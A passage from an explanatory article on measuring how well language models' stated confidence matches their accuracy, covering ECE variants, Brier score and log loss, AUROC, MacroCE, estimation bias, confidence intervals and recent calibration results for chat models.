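Their smooth ECE replaces the bins with a bell-shaped curve. For each answer, take the outcome (1 or 0) minus the confidence, and spread this difference over nearby confidence levels using a curve of width σ. Average these curves over all the answers, then measure the total area between the resulting curve and zero, ignoring sign. Differences with opposite signs cancel if they are within about σ of each other, and no bin edge can separate them. In symbols, with confidence c, outcome y and bell curve K,

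smooth ECE at width σ = ∫ |average of K(t, c) × (y − c)| dt.

A very wide curve would let almost all the errors cancel out, and a very narrow one would bring back the jumps. Błasiok and Nakkiran therefore use the one width at which the measured error equals the width itself, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose a width. They prove that the resulting error is at least half the distance to the nearest calibrated set of confidences and at most twice the square root of that distance.

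For the 100 answers, the smooth ECE is about 0.099. It falls between the signed gap and the ECE because the underconfidence at 0.55 partly cancels the overconfidence at 0.75. But smoothing has no clear advantage here. Błasiok and Nakkiran consider it reasonable to give each value its own bin when a predictor uses only a few values, such as Finnish rain forecasts in multiples of 10%. The same applies to self-consistency from ten samples and to any model that states only round percentages. Smoothing is more useful for token probabilities, which can take any value.

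Chatterjee and Barber's rankECE approximates the squared error (0.0135 in the example) without using bins or curves. It sorts the answers by confidence, subtracts each answer's confidence from its outcome, multiplies each difference by the next answer's, and averages the products. If a model is overconfident at some level, the differences there average below zero, so the products of neighbouring differences average above zero. If the model is calibrated, the products average zero. On average, rankECE does not exceed the true value, whereas ordinary binned ECE tends to be too high in small samples.

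### Scoring each answer: the Brier score and log loss

The measures above compare averages. The Brier score compares each confidence with its own outcome and averages the squared differences, so it needs no bins. A correct answer at 0.95 has a penalty of 0.05² = 0.0025, and an incorrect one has a penalty of 0.95² = 0.9025. The full calculation is:

| Confidence | Correct answers | Incorrect answers | Total penalty |
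|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 32 × 0.0025 = 0.08 | 8 × 0.9025 = 7.22 | 7.30 |
| 0.75 | 26 × 0.0625 = 1.625 | 14 × 0.5625 = 7.875 | 9.50 |
| 0.55 | 12 × 0.2025 = 2.43 | 8 × 0.3025 = 2.42 | 4.85 |

The total is 21.65, so the Brier score is 21.65/100 = 0.2165. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Brier summed the squared errors for both "rain" and "no rain", which doubles every score, so the 0.42 for constant 30% forecasts would be 0.21 on today's scale.

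A little algebra shows why hedging can't improve a forecaster's expected Brier score. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has probability q but announces p. The expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster can't change q(1 − q). The other term, (p − q)², is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so announcing q gives the lowest expected penalty. A forecaster who thinks rain has a 70% chance expects a penalty of 0.21 for announcing 0.7, 0.25 for announcing 0.9 and 0.30 for announcing 1.

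Rules with this property are called proper. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by forecasting the actual distribution of outcomes, and as strictly proper if no other forecast does equally well. The Brier score is strictly proper.

The squaring is essential. If the penalty were the plain distance between forecast and outcome, the same forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.42 for announcing 0.7 but only 0.30 for announcing 1. Jolliffe and Stephenson show in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* that under this rule, forecasters always minimize their expected penalty by announcing 0 or 1, whichever is closer to their belief.

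This argument applies whether or not a language model has beliefs or motives. Training a model to lower its Brier score pushes its confidences towards the actual chance that its answers are correct, while training it to lower the plain distance pushes them towards 0 and 1.

Unlike the Brier score, ECE does not reward a forecaster for reporting the best available probabilities. Suppose a forecaster correctly judges that half of a set of events each have a 90% chance of happening and the other half a 50% chance. Reporting 70% for every event gives an ECE of zero, the same as reporting 90% and 50%, but it worsens the Brier score from 0.17 to 0.21.

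Log loss is the other common strictly proper rule. The penalty is −ln c for a correct answer with confidence c and −ln(1 − c) for an incorrect one. Minimising q(−ln p) + (1 − q)(−ln(1 − p)) again gives p = q. For the 100 answers:

| Confidence | Correct answers | Incorrect answers | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 32 × 0.051 | 8 × 2.996 | 25.61 |
| 0.75 | 26 × 0.288 | 14 × 1.386 | 26.89 |
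| 0.55 | 12 × 0.598 | 8 × 0.799 | 13.56 |

The log loss is 66.06/100 = 0.661.

Log loss penalises confident errors much more than the Brier score does. If the model had given 0.99 instead of 0.95 to its 40 most confident answers, the Brier score would have risen by about 3%, from 0.2165 to 0.222, and the log loss by about 17%, from 0.661 to 0.776. One wrong answer with a confidence of exactly 1 makes the log loss infinite. Models sometimes state 100% when they verbalise their confidence, so evaluators have to cap the figures just below 1. The choice of cap can affect the result more than anything in the data.

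A model's log loss can also get worse while its accuracy improves. When Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer image network, its log loss on test images worsened over a period in which its error rate fell from 29% to 27%.

### Splitting the Brier score into three parts

A Brier score of 0.2165 does not show whether the problem is bad calibration, weak discrimination or low accuracy. Murphy, the meteorologist, showed in 1973 how to separate these influences, and Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives a simple derivation. It compares three sets of confidences for the same answers:

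- the model's own confidences, which score 0.2165;
- the same confidences after perfect recalibration, with 0.95 replaced by 0.80, 0.75 by 0.65 and 0.55 by 0.60, which score 0.203;
- the overall accuracy, 0.70, given to every answer, which scores 0.21.

Perfect recalibration would lower the score from 0.2165 to 0.203. The difference, 0.0135, is the calibration error, and it equals the mean squared gap above. Meteorologists call it "reliability", although a higher value means a less reliable forecast.

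The resolution is how much the recalibrated confidences improve on the constant, 0.21 − 0.203 = 0.007. It can also be computed from how far each bin's accuracy is from the overall accuracy:

0.4 × (0.80 − 0.70)² + 0.4 × (0.65 − 0.70)² + 0.2 × (0.60 − 0.70)² = 0.007.

If all three bins had an accuracy of 0.70, the confidences would not separate better answers from worse ones, and the resolution would be zero.

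The outcome variance is the score of the constant, 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21. It depends only on accuracy and is largest, at 0.25, when half the answers are right. Putting the parts together,

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + outcome variance
0.2165 = 0.0135 − 0.007 + 0.21.

The model would therefore have scored better by giving every answer a confidence of 0.70. Its confidences contain some information, which lowers the score by 0.007, but their miscalibration raises it by 0.0135. Zhu and Ebert, in a guide to checking weather forecasts, explain that statistical correction can always improve reliability but cannot improve resolution. In the example, the best correction would remove the 0.0135 and lower the score to 0.203. Lowering it further would require confidences that better distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

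*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) proves that the same split works for all proper scores. For log loss, the example gives 0.067 − 0.017 + 0.611 = 0.661, again worse than the constant's 0.611.

Berta and colleagues use this idea to estimate calibration error without bins. They fit a correction on some of the answers and measure how much it improves the score on the rest. A fitted correction can't beat the perfect one on average, so the estimate tends to be too low. The method applies directly to squared error, through the Brier score. They also prove that no single proper score yields the absolute error used in ECE, so for that they use a score that changes with the confidence being scored.

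Murphy's three parts add up exactly to the Brier score only if all the answers in a bin have the same confidence. For bins with mixed confidences, *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, by Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, adds the variance of the confidences within the bin and subtracts twice their covariance with the outcomes. If all 100 answers go into one bin, the calibration error is 0.09² = 0.0081, the resolution is zero and the three parts sum to 0.2181. Adding the variance (0.0224) and subtracting twice the covariance (0.024) gives the true Brier score, 0.2165. In forecasts of Pacific sea temperatures, Stephenson and colleagues found that the three parts overshot the true score by up to 25% when they used few bins. Siegert's score differences add up exactly whatever the bins, although the evaluator still has to choose how to recalibrate.

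### Ranking correct answers above incorrect ones

AUROC uses only the order of the confidences. Pairing each of the 70 correct answers with each of the 30 incorrect ones gives 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs. A pair scores 1 if the correct answer has the higher confidence, ½ if the two tie, and 0 if the correct answer has the lower confidence.

Each of the 32 correct answers at 0.95 beats the 22 incorrect answers with lower confidence and ties with 8, for a score of 26. Each of the 26 correct answers at 0.75 beats 8 and ties with 14, for a score of 15. Each of the 12 at 0.55 beats none and ties with 8, for a score of 4. So

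AUROC = (32 × 26 + 26 × 15 + 12 × 4)/2,100 = 1,270/2,100 ≈ 0.605.

The AUROC of 0.605 is only a little better than guessing. About a third of the pairs are ties, which pull the AUROC towards 0.5, and a model that used more confidence levels might have separated some of them. Recalibrating the three levels to 0.80, 0.65 and 0.60 leaves the AUROC unchanged because the levels stay in the same order.

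### Instance-level error and MacroCE

A model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.30 and is right 30% of the time has an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5. *Re-Examining Calibration* (Si, Min and colleagues, 2022) tested a similar baseline on a system that finds Wikipedia passages and extracts answers from them. The baseline gave every answer the same confidence, equal to the system's accuracy on earlier questions. It had the lowest ECE of the methods tested, 0.020, compared with 0.304 for the uncorrected system. On a harder set of questions, where accuracy was 24.5%, a standard correction moved every confidence to between 0.1 and 0.5. This lowered the ECE but gave users little to help them tell right answers from wrong.

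Si and colleagues blamed averaging within bins, and first considered removing the bins. Their instance-level calibration error is the average distance between each confidence and its outcome. For the 100 answers,

(32 × 0.05 + 8 × 0.95 + 26 × 0.25 + 14 × 0.75 + 12 × 0.45 + 8 × 0.55)/100 = 0.36.

They found a fault in this too. If a model is usually right, it can score well by always being confident, because its few wrong answers hardly affect the average. MacroCE therefore computes the average distance separately for correct and incorrect answers, then takes the mean of the two. In the example, the distance is 13.5/70 = 0.193 for correct answers and 22.5/30 = 0.75 for incorrect ones, so

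MacroCE = (0.193 + 0.75)/2 = 0.471.

A system that gives every answer the same confidence has a MacroCE of 0.5, so the baseline with the lowest ECE scores poorly on MacroCE. When Si and colleagues resampled their data to make accuracy 10%, 50% or 90%, the uncorrected system's ECE changed a great deal, while its MacroCE stayed about the same.

Despite its name, MacroCE does not measure calibration as defined here. Rearranging the formula gives

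MacroCE = ½ × (1 − mean confidence of correct answers + mean confidence of incorrect answers).

MacroCE depends only on the difference between the average confidence on correct answers and the average confidence on wrong answers, which are 0.807 and 0.75 in the example. Subtracting 0.09 from every confidence would bring the signed gap to zero but leave MacroCE at 0.471. Perfect recalibration would worsen MacroCE slightly, to 0.483, and raise the instance-level error from 0.36 to 0.406.

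Both measures use plain distance, which Jolliffe and Stephenson showed to be improper. In the example, instance-level error is lowest if the model gives every answer a confidence of 1. MacroCE improves to 0.405 if the model gives 1 to its 40 most confident answers and 0 to the other 60, even though 38 of those 60 are right. Jolliffe and Stephenson also proved that a score which averages a separate penalty for each forecast can't both be proper and give all constant forecasts the same result. For a model with a given accuracy, MacroCE is such an average and gives all constant forecasts the same result, so it can't be proper.

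Si and colleagues prefer plain distance because squared error favours middling confidences, which they consider less useful to someone deciding whether to accept an answer. They tested this with 20 people, five in each of four conditions, who judged 100 of the system's answers as correct or incorrect. Some saw confidences from the standard correction, with an ECE of 0.047 and a MacroCE of 0.425. Others saw confidences of only 0 or 1, based on whether versions of the model saved during training agreed, with an ECE of 0.331 and a MacroCE of 0.317. The people shown 0 or 1 did slightly better, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.58 compared with 0.54.

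The result supports MacroCE for that task, which was a yes-or-no judgement and so suited a confidence of 0 or 1. But it doesn't show that people would be better off with only those two values when a mistake does far more harm than a delay, as with medical answers. A patient may want a second opinion on an answer with a 65% or 90% chance of being right, but not on one with a 99.9% chance. Si and colleagues acknowledge that some applications need intermediate confidence values.

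### Choosing a measure

A Brier score looks like a single verdict on a model's confidence, but accuracy can dominate it. Take again the calibrated model that always gives 0.6 and is right 60% of the time, and the overconfident one that always gives 0.99 and is right 90% of the time. Their Brier scores are

- 0 − 0 + 0.24 = 0.24 for the first model;
- 0.0081 − 0 + 0.09 = 0.0981 for the second.

The second has the better Brier score only because it is more accurate.

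Comparing weather forecasters on the same days reduces this problem, because the outcome variance depends on the weather and is the same for all of them. Language models produce the answers on which they are scored, so each model has its own outcome variance. This can favour the less accurate model. The model that gives 0.30 to every answer and is right 30% of the time has a Brier score of 0.21. The model in the main example has a worse score, 0.2165, although it is right 70% of the time and its confidences carry some information about which answers are right.

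One remedy is to compare each Brier score with the outcome variance at the model's own accuracy. The Brier skill score is 1 minus the ratio of the Brier score to that variance. In the example it is 1 − 0.2165/0.21 = −0.03. A score of zero means the model did no better than if it had always given its overall accuracy as its confidence. Jolliffe and Stephenson warn that the skill score is not, strictly speaking, a proper score when the accuracy comes from the same answers, though the effect disappears in large samples.

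Smooth ECE also needs to be reported with another measure. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) points out that smooth ECE's diagrams leave out sharpness, a property related to resolution, and that this makes it hard to choose between two corrections that both give low calibration error.

The choice of measure depends on how people will use the confidence. For example, a clinic that sends every answer below 0.8 to a nurse needs both low calibration error and good ranking. Evaluators can report at least the accuracy, signed gap, ECE and AUROC, since each is easy to compute from the same two columns and none can be worked out from the others.

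| Question | Measure | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Is confidence too high or too low overall? | Signed gap | 0.09 |
| How far is confidence from accuracy on average? | ECE | 0.11 |
| What if small changes in confidence move answers between bins? | Smooth ECE | 0.099 |
| How large is the error if big gaps count for more? | Root-mean-square calibration error | 0.116 |
| How large is the worst gap? | Maximum calibration error | 0.15 |
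| How good are the confidences as probabilities, with accuracy included? | Brier score; log loss | 0.2165; 0.661 |
| Are they better than giving every answer the overall accuracy? | Brier score against outcome variance | 0.2165 against 0.21, so no |
| Do correct answers rank above incorrect ones? | AUROC | 0.605 |
| How far apart are the average confidences of correct and incorrect answers? | MacroCE (0.5 means no difference) | 0.471 |

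## How far to trust a calibration score

An evaluator computes a calibration score from a set of marked answers, but usually wants to know how well calibrated the model will be on other questions. If the set is small, the score can be far from the model's calibration on those questions. ECE tends to be too high, most of all for the best-calibrated models.

### Why a calibrated model gets an ECE above zero

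If a perfectly calibrated model gives 20 answers with confidence 0.8, on average 16 are right, but exactly 16 are right only about 22% of the time. If 14 or 18 are right, the bin has a gap of 0.10 between confidence and accuracy. Over many samples, the signed gaps would average zero. But ECE ignores their signs, so a bin with too many right answers can't offset a bin with too few.

A standard formula gives the size of the effect. If a bin holds n answers that are each right with probability p, the share of right answers has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). For a bell-shaped distribution, the average distance from the mean is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times the standard deviation. So

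expected gap in a calibrated bin ≈ 0.8 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

Even a perfectly calibrated model has an expected calibration error (ECE) above zero when it is measured on a limited number of answers. If 200 answers fall equally into ten bins, each bin holds 20. Assuming that p(1 − p) is typically 0.16, its value at a confidence of 0.8, the expected gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin is about 0.8 standard errors, or 0.8 × √(0.16/20) ≈ 0.07. The expected ECE is therefore also about 0.07. With 2,000 answers, it is about 0.02.

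| Answers | ECE from chance, 5 bins | 10 bins | 20 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.050 | 0.071 | 0.101 |
| 2,000 | 0.016 | 0.023 | 0.032 |
| 10,000 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.014 |

The part of the expected calibration error (ECE) that is due to chance halves with four times as many answers and doubles with four times as many bins. It also depends on the model's confidences. With 20 answers per bin, a calibrated model would get an ECE of about 0.04 if its confidences were all near 0.95, and about 0.09 if they were all near 0.5.

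In small samples, chance error makes well-calibrated models look worse but hardly changes the scores of badly calibrated ones, which narrows the difference between them. For example, if a bin's true gap is 0.15 and the standard deviation of the observed gap is 0.09, most samples show a gap in the same direction as the true one, and the errors above and below 0.15 nearly cancel. The average size of the observed gap, ignoring its sign, is then about 0.153.

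The 100 answers in the main example had an ECE of 0.11. To see how much of this could be due to chance, an evaluator can keep the model's confidences, randomly mark each answer correct with probability equal to its confidence, and recompute the ECE, repeating this many times. These simulated models are calibrated by construction, yet their ECE would average about 0.05 and reach 0.11 about 2% of the time. The real model is probably miscalibrated, but its true calibration error is probably below 0.11.

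### Choosing the bins

Using fewer bins reduces chance error but lets more overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out within each bin. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues measured this trade-off by simulation in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2022). They chose a distribution of confidences and a curve giving the true accuracy at each confidence, both modelled on real image classifiers, so they could calculate the true calibration error. They then drew samples and compared the estimate from each with the true error. Binned ECE could be too high or too low, and the best number of bins grew with the sample size.

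They also compared bins of equal width with bins holding equal numbers of answers, and found that the equal-count bins gave a less biased score. A confident classifier gives most of its answers confidences near 1, so equal-width bins spread its few uncertain answers over many nearly empty bins, where chance produces large gaps between confidence and accuracy.

When a model states its confidence, equal-count bins can split answers that have the same confidence. If 60 answers have a confidence of exactly 0.95, dividing them among three bins of 20 adds chance error without separating any confidence levels. Keeping answers with equal confidence in the same bin avoids this.

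### Estimators that allow for chance

Squared calibration error is easier to correct for sampling bias than absolute error. In a bin where every answer has the same confidence, the expected squared gap between confidence and measured accuracy is the true squared gap plus p(1 − p)/n, where p is the true accuracy in the bin and n is the number of answers. An evaluator can estimate the second term and subtract it. Researchers in meteorology and statistics published this kind of correction in 2012, and Kumar, Liang and Ma proposed a debiased estimator for machine learning in 2019.

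In the main example, the squared calibration error was 0.0135. The usual estimate of the chance term is accuracy × (1 − accuracy), divided by one less than the number of answers in the bin:

0.4 × 0.16/39 + 0.4 × 0.2275/39 + 0.2 × 0.24/19 = 0.0065.

Subtracting the squared error expected from chance leaves 0.0070, so the root-mean-square error falls from 0.116 to 0.084. The corrected value for the 0.55 bin alone is negative, because its gap of 0.05 is smaller than chance would typically produce with 20 answers. The estimate for a whole model can also be negative.

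Roelofs and colleagues proposed another remedy, setting the number of bins automatically. Their "sweep" starts with two equal-count bins and adds more until accuracy falls from one bin to the next, then uses the last number before that happened. The sweep had less bias than the debiased estimator for miscalibrated models but more for perfectly calibrated ones. The researchers also used each measure to choose among three corrections for each of ten image classifiers. Ordinary ECE led to the same choice as their best estimate of the true error for three classifiers, and the sweep did for seven.

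The sweep assumes that accuracy never falls as confidence rises. Roelofs and colleagues justify this assumption for classifiers trained to maximise the probability of the right label, but it is less secure for the percentages a chatbot states when asked.

V-ECE, the method from Berta and colleagues that fits a correction on some answers and tests it on others, needs no bins. For absolute error, the correction only has to predict the right direction, meaning whether the model is overconfident or underconfident. For each held-out answer, the evaluator takes confidence minus outcome if the correction predicts overconfidence, or outcome minus confidence if it predicts underconfidence, and averages these differences to get the estimate. If the 100 answers in the main example were the held-out ones and all three directions were right, the estimate would be 0.06 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.11. If the correction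 wrongly predicted overconfidence at 0.55, the last term would change sign and the estimate would be 0.09. For a calibrated model, the differences average zero whichever direction the correction predicts, so chance errors do not build up.

Berta and colleagues tested V-ECE on 176 binary classifiers. They redrew the labels from known probabilities so they could calculate the true error. Most methods that fit and measure on the same answers, as binned ECE does, overestimated the absolute error in 69% to 98% of trials. Versions of V-ECE did so in 13% to 34%. V-ECE's typical estimate was 84% of the true absolute error but 37% of the true squared error.

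V-ECE's absolute error was no lower overall than that of ordinary ECE with 15 equal-count bins. Methods that reuse the same answers also ranked the classifiers on each dataset better. Marking a language model's answers right or wrong also gives a binary outcome, so an evaluator may gain little by replacing equal-count bins. But the classifiers worked on tabular data, and many were already well calibrated, so the results could differ for an overconfident chatbot.

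RankECE estimates the squared calibration error by multiplying the errors of answers with neighbouring confidences. Chatterjee and Barber tested it on four sentiment classifiers with samples of 100 to 10,000 Amazon reviews, and it came closer than binned estimates to an estimate from 50,000 reviews. Using ten bins worked well for only two of the four classifiers, and increasing the number of bins in proportion to the sample size left a bias that did not shrink as the sample grew.

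The basic version of rankECE assumes that no two confidences are equal. In the main example, 40 answers share a confidence of 0.95, and eight of them are wrong. These 40 answers contribute about 0.063 to rankECE if the eight wrong ones happen to be adjacent in the list, but about −0.007 if they are separated. Chatterjee and Barber extend the definition to ties, and an evaluator working with stated percentages needs that version.

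No estimator of calibration error works for every model. Chatterjee and Barber adapt an earlier proof that, for any estimator and any sample size, some pattern of right and wrong answers makes the average estimate badly wrong. If the confidences cover a range around 0.5, the estimate of squared calibration error can be off by 0.125. Most exact confidences occur only once in a sample, so the sample can't distinguish calibrated guessing from a model that is always right at 0.5001 and always wrong at 0.5002. Useful estimates depend on assuming that accuracy changes fairly smoothly with confidence.

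### Confidence intervals

The signed gap is the average of confidence minus outcome, so the usual 95% interval for a mean applies. In the main example, this difference has a standard deviation of 0.456 across the 100 answers, which gives a standard error of 0.0456. The interval for the signed gap of 0.09 therefore runs from about 0.00 to 0.18. Narrowing it to one percentage point either side of the estimate would take about 8,000 answers.

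Many evaluators use the bootstrap instead. They draw 100 answers at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, then recompute the score, and they repeat this a thousand times or more. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of these scores. The method suits averages such as the signed gap and the Brier score, but it can fail for ECE. Chance error in the original answers has already made the ECE estimate too high, and each redrawing adds more error, so the bootstrap scores tend to be higher still.

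In *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error*, Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) confirmed in simulations with 100 data points that when the true error was small, the bootstrap's 90% intervals contained it much less than 90% of the time. They derived an interval for the root-mean-square error from the debiased estimator. Its formula accounts for the estimator varying less when the model is calibrated, and the interval includes zero when the estimate is small enough.

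The method used to compute a confidence interval can change the conclusion about whether a model is well calibrated. Sun and colleagues estimated a calibration error of 4.5% for a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease. The bootstrap interval ran from 3.0% to 11.3%, which suggests miscalibration, but the interval from their own method ran from 0% to 8.3%, which does not rule out perfect calibration.

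They also asked four language models to state their confidence in their answers to the 100 business ethics questions in MMLU. Ordinary ECEs with 20 bins were 37.3% for Llama 2 7B, 13.9% for Llama 3 8B, 9.0% for Qwen3 8B and 7.2% for Qwen3 14B. By their method, only Llama 2 was significantly miscalibrated. This is plausible because, by the formula for chance error, a calibrated model would get an ECE of about 6% even if its confidences filled only four of the 20 bins, with 25 answers in each.

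With 100 questions, a model could be several points off and still show no significant miscalibration. The theory behind the interval also assumes that confidences spread over the whole range, but the percentages models state usually cluster at a few values.

A confidence interval accounts only for chance variation in which answers were sampled. It can't correct for the model having seen the test during training. When Sun and colleagues replaced part of an image classifier's test set with its own training images, the estimated error fell. When they used only training images, the estimated error was close to zero, because the network had learned those answers almost perfectly.

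Most intervals also assume that answers are independent, which is wrong when a question appears more than once. An evaluator might sample ten answers to each of 200 questions, or ask each question in several languages. If the model gets one attempt at a question wrong, it is likely to get the others wrong too. With m attempts per question and a correlation of r between their marks, the variance of an average is 1 + (m − 1)r times the variance for independent answers. With ten attempts and a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 5.5 times as large, so 2,000 answers carry about as much information as 364 independent ones. If repeats fall in the same bin, a calibrated model's ECE with ten bins would be about 0.05 instead of 0.02.

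The remedy is to resample questions, keeping all the answers to each one together. If two models were tested on the same questions, the evaluator uses each resample for both, so that a sample with many hard questions affects both scores. Resampling this way makes the intervals more realistic but doesn't remove ECE's upward bias.

### Testing the measures where the true probabilities are known

Grading an answer as right or wrong doesn't show how likely it was to be right. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using three invented worlds: peer review, company defaults and a worker AI that may be leaking a secret. In each, a program draws hidden facts at random, applies a fixed rule to decide the outcome, and writes a memo revealing some of the facts. Adding up the probabilities of every combination of hidden facts that fits the memo gives the exact probability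 of each outcome.

In the leak world, for example, the secret is one of 26 letters. Half the time, the worker writes it at a particular position in a file name of random letters. Suppose the memo narrows the secret to eight letters and the letter at that position is one of them. If there was a leak, the probability of seeing that letter there is 1/26. If there wasn't, the probability of seeing that letter and the secret being among the eight is 1/26 × 8/26. The probability of a leak is therefore 26/(26 + 8), or about 0.765.

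Dai and colleagues calculated multicalibration error for the true probabilities, treating them as a model's predictions. In their test, this error was the largest discrepancy across about 50 overlapping groups and ten confidence bins. The correct value is zero, but the estimate was above zero at every sample size in both settings they tested, and approached zero only as the sample grew. Chance error also inflates ordinary ECE, but taking the largest of several hundred discrepancies exaggerates it, so their numbers don't apply to ECE.

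When the true probabilities are known, models can also be tested more directly. Dai and colleagues scored 16 models by how much their log loss exceeded that of the true probabilities, which is the part of the loss a better forecaster could avoid. After seeing 25 marked examples, GPT-5.6 Terra did best on peer review and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did best on the other two worlds. Unlike a calibration error, this score penalises a model that predicts the overall rate of the outcome for every case.

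The memos use fixed templates, and the models have to learn invented rules from a few examples. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a model's confidence matches its accuracy on factual questions. The worlds are more useful for checking the measures, because they provide the measures' correct values, which are rarely available elsewhere.

### Comparing models with different accuracies

More data would not settle every comparison, because accuracy affects ECE as well as the Brier score. Suppose two models give every answer a confidence of 0.9, and one is right 80% of the time and the other 60%. Their ECEs are 0.1 and 0.3, and their Brier scores are

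- 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.17;
- 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33.

The models express confidence in the same way, and only their accuracy differs. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, argue that such scores are unfair for comparing models, because the more accurate one can win without being any better at judging its own answers. They propose three comparisons that control for accuracy:

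- **Instance-aligned** comparison keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong.
- **Distribution-aligned** comparison keeps every question but reweights the more accurate model's answers until its accuracy matches the other's. In the example, its right answers get a weight of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 and its wrong ones 0.4/0.2 = 2, and both ECEs become 0.3.
- **Candidate-aligned** comparison asks both models for their confidence in the same answers, usually the one each model gave.

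Yang and colleagues applied these to eight pairs of open-weight models. Three pairs each had a small and a large model from the same family (Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 or GPT-OSS). The other five each had a single Qwen3 or GPT-OSS model run with more and with less reasoning. They tested the models on two sets of factual questions (FreshQA and TriviaQA) and three harder reasoning tests (GPQA Diamond, LiveBench and MMLU-Pro). They obtained confidence by asking for a percentage, by P(True) and by self-consistency.

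Across the 40 combinations of model pair and dataset, the difference in accuracy correlated at −0.67 with the difference in ECE, so the more accurate model tended to have lower ECE. This is partly because of how ECE is calculated. For a model that is overconfident in every bin, ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy, so it falls whenever accuracy rises and confidence stays the same.

Controlling for accuracy reversed the ranking in 265 of 720 comparisons, or 37%. Reversals were much less common when the two models' accuracies were within 10 points. Yang and colleagues resampled the questions 2,000 times, drawing the same ones for both models. Of the 265 reversals, 122 persisted in at least 95% of the resamples. Those 122 are 17% of all comparisons, a safer figure to quote than 37%.

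The three comparisons can also disagree with one another. On TriviaQA, the larger Qwen2.5 model was right 71.7% of the time and the smaller one 41.4%. The ECEs of their stated confidences were:

| Comparison | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| No control for accuracy | 0.328 | 0.206 |
| Instance-aligned | 0.270 | 0.276 |
| Distribution-aligned | 0.328 | 0.400 |
| Candidate-aligned | 0.284 | 0.186 |

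Yang and colleagues recommend distribution-aligned comparison as the default because it uses all the questions and usually agrees with instance-aligned comparison. But it can penalise a model for being calibrated. Suppose model A gives every answer a confidence of 0.9 and is right 90% of the time, while model B gives every answer 0.6 and is right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. Reweighting A's answers to 60% accuracy raises its ECE from zero to 0.3, while B's stays at zero. If A also correctly answers every question that B does, instance-aligned comparison favours A instead, with an ECE of 0.04 against B's 0.26.

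However, changing the accuracy while keeping the confidences changes what is being measured. The model that gives 0.9 and is right 60% of the time is worse calibrated than the one that is right 80% of the time, and someone who relied on its confidence would be misled more often. The reweighted ECE instead measures how confident a model is when it is right and when it is wrong.

A model can have a lower ECE because its answers are better or because its confidence is more cautious. Reporting accuracy, AUROC, and the average confidence on right and on wrong answers alongside the ordinary ECE helps show which. AUROC is useful here because it stays the same when all the right answers get one weight and all the wrong answers get another. It ignores how high the confidence is, which the two averages show.

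Yang and colleagues did not test commercial models. They also did not check whether their rankings predict which model would be better at deciding when to pass a question to a person. Their method controls only for how many answers are right, so comparing groups within one model still requires matching the groups' questions on difficulty.

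## How well calibrated current language models are

Most current chat models are overconfident on hard questions, and many are underconfident on easy ones. The gap between confidence and accuracy depends on the questions, the prompt and the measure as well as the model, so a model that is well calibrated on one test may be poorly calibrated on another.

### Before and after instruction tuning

Early large language models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues tested models before instruction tuning and found that the probabilities they gave to the option letters closely matched their accuracy on a wide range of tests. Larger models were better calibrated. A model tuned on people's ratings gave probabilities that were too extreme, but softening them all by one fixed amount largely fixed this, which suggests that tuning had exaggerated the model's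 confidence without destroying the information in it.

Two reliability diagrams in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 show that the model was less well calibrated after tuning. On part of MMLU, its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.007 before tuning to 0.074 after it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues later found that calibration worsened similarly in six open-weight models.

Evidence from token probabilities is scarce for current chatbots, because few companies release them. Reasoning also makes the probabilities of the answer letters harder to interpret. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that a model that has already written "the answer should be C" is bound to favour C afterwards. Most recent studies therefore ask the model to state its confidence.

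### Hard questions and easy questions

Michael and colleagues collected stated confidences from 11 models, including GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on six sets of questions. They preregistered the study, committing to their analyses in advance. The models' average confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%, so they were overconfident by 9 percentage points.

That average depends on the mix of tests. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from the US law school admission test, where they were right 58.6% of the time. They did much better on science trivia and reading comprehension, where all but the smallest model were underconfident. Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect, and Lichtenstein and Fischhoff described it in people in 1977. The logic puzzle result is based on only 86 questions, because the analysis kept just those that every model had answered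 in a usable form.

Logic puzzles differ from science trivia in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues also built LifeEval, a test in which only the difficulty can vary. Each question gives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the actual probability. With a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the actual probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, average confidence was 80.5% and the actual probability was 92.0%.

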